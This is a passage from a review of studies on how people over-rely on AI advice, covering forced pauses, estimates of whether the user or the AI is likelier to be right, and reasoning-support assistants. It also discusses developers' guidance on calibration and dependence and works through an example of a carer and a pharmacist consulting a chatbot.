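| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found it when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row follows from the first two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy sharply when people saw them immediately, and the forced pauses reversed less than half of that drop. The pauses also seem to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, though that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the pauses.

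Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. By these figures, pausing on every question would leave accuracy unchanged if the AI were right about 79% of the time, and would lower it by about four percentage points if the AI were right 95% of the time. The estimate is rough, and people might respond differently to a better AI, but it suggests pausing only on questions the system has a real chance of getting wrong.

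A pause also does little for people who can't find an answer on their own. People without the AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals it got wrong, so participants who stopped to think had a fair chance of noticing the mistake. On a task where people working alone are right only 10% of the time, more thinking time would rarely produce a better answer. Pauses may therefore be least useful to the people who most need protection from bad advice on complex, unfamiliar tasks.

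People also found the system more complex with the pauses, rating it 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked it slightly less, but not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who trusted and liked their version less did better when the AI's suggestions were wrong. This is a correlation, and people may have trusted the AI less because they had caught its mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI help with writing, reports that too much interruption can raise mental effort and make people perform worse.

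Pauses may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues compared participants who enjoy demanding thought with those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). But only people who enjoy demanding thought got significantly better at the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, and they improved only from 2% to 11%.

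### Taking account of who is likelier to be right

Most of these designs treat every user and question alike. In *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?*, Ma and colleagues (2023) instead estimated how likely each person was to be right on each case. To do this, they modeled how that person made decisions and measured how well the model did on similar cases. They then compared this estimate with the AI's chance of being right and used the result to change what the person saw. In an experiment with 293 people, this produced more appropriate trust in the AI than showing only the AI's confidence.

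Of the tested designs, this one comes closest to what complex and unfamiliar tasks seem to require, because it allows for questions that are hard for the person but easy for the program, or the reverse. But the system needs a record of the user's decisions on similar cases, which a hospital or an insurer might have but a chatbot usually won't. Even where a record exists, it may contain few cases that resemble a complex task.

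### Supporting the person's own reasoning

A system can also help without recommending anything. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people manage an investment portfolio, choosing from 31 funds, for an imaginary client, a cautious 40-year-old investing for about ten years. One AI assistant recommended funds directly. The other asked participants to write down what they planned to do and why, then inserted comments into their text.

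The assistant that commented on participants' plans fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better portfolios. The one that made recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less effort to use. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred, and their preference depended partly on their expertise and how they made decisions.

With 21 people, the difference in results is only suggestive. No single portfolio is correct, so the study can't measure how often people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. People also need to have a plan before they can write one down. Someone who knows nothing about funds may write a paragraph that is too vague for useful comments, or may want a recommendation because she can't write the paragraph.

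Professionals may be better placed to benefit from continuous support. Reicherts and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots received a recommendation, continuous support, or both. The continuous support gathered relevant information and pointed out constraints at nearby airports. Pilots accepted it more readily than the recommendation and overrelied on it less, and those who received both kinds of help decided faster. The pilots' main difficulty was collecting information from several sources, so the system did this for them and left them to interpret it, which they were good at.

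### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents on how their models should behave, and both documents deal with uncertainty and dependence. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, so that its confidence matches how likely it is to be right, and to be open about that confidence. Anthropic also tells Claude not to try to increase people's reliance on it. Reliance can be fine if the person would approve of it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming.

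The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to take more care in doing so when a mistake would be serious. Their guidance on dependence is mainly about users who become isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

The experiments support the aim of these rules on uncertainty, but they suggest that reporting confidence honestly may not be enough. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no clear difference, so users could still accept a model's doubtful answers even if it followed the rules perfectly.

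The rules on dependence address a different problem from overreliance as psychologists measure it, so developers would need to measure both. A person can be glad, even on reflection, that she relies on a chatbot for medical questions while following wrong answers she would have rejected if she had checked them. Someone who follows only right answers may still become unable to manage without them.

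### A novice and an expert with the same question

Suppose a carer and a pharmacist each ask a chatbot whether a patient with failing kidneys should stay on a certain medicine. On yes-or-no questions this hard, the carer would be right 55% of the time on her own and the pharmacist 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, the chance that the chatbot is right when it disagrees with each of them is as follows.

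| Chatbot's chance of being right on this question | When it disagrees with the carer | When it disagrees with the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 77% |
| 80% | 77% | 41% |
| 60% | 55% | 21% |

If the chatbot is 95% accurate, both the carer and the pharmacist should follow it. At 80%, the carer should follow it, but the pharmacist should keep her own answer unless the chatbot points out something she has missed. At 60%, the chatbot's answer is barely better than the carer's guess and much worse than the pharmacist's judgement.

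For the carer, a confident chatbot should give a plain answer and a quick way to check it, such as the relevant line of the medicine's official leaflet. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues directly support making answers easier to check, but a route through a maze is easier to check than a claim about kidneys, and she may not understand the leaflet. Asking for her own answer first would probably achieve little, since it would be close to a guess. This is an inference from how pauses work, because the meal experiment did not compare people by how much they knew about food.

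If the chatbot has only a 60% chance of being right, it should tell the carer that it can't settle the question and refer her to a pharmacist. In real life a referral is often the best advice available, but this recommendation is also an inference, because participants in the meal, bicycle and test-score experiments had nobody else to ask.

The chatbot could ask the pharmacist what she thinks before it answers. The meal experiment supports this for online participants, but experts may then defend their first answer, as experienced radiologists reportedly do. It may be safer for the chatbot to present the relevant facts first, such as the patient's latest blood results and the other medicines that strain the kidneys, and give its verdict afterwards. The best evidence for that approach is the study of pilots, whose job is very different from a pharmacist's.

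The pharmacist should also be able to correct the chatbot's assumptions, for example if it has used an old test result. Based on the experiments on adjustable forecasts, she would then probably accept its advice more readily. But the participants in those experiments were mostly students or people recruited online, and they could adjust a number up or down, so applying the results to a professional with a yes-or-no question is again an inference.

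A chatbot often can't tell whether its user is a novice or an expert. It could ask, but people are poor judges of their own knowledge, and in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues those who felt more familiar with a topic accepted more wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time. If it encourages a carer to trust her own judgement, she gets 55 out of 100 questions right instead of 80. If it persuades a pharmacist to follow every answer, the pharmacist gets 80 right instead of 85. With these numbers, a chatbot that is unsure about its user should assume that she is a novice, because treating an expert as a novice loses fewer correct answers than the reverse. If the chatbot were right only 60% of the time, the pharmacist would lose 25 correct answers by following it and the carer would lose only five by ignoring it, so it should then leave the decision to the user or refer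 her to someone else.
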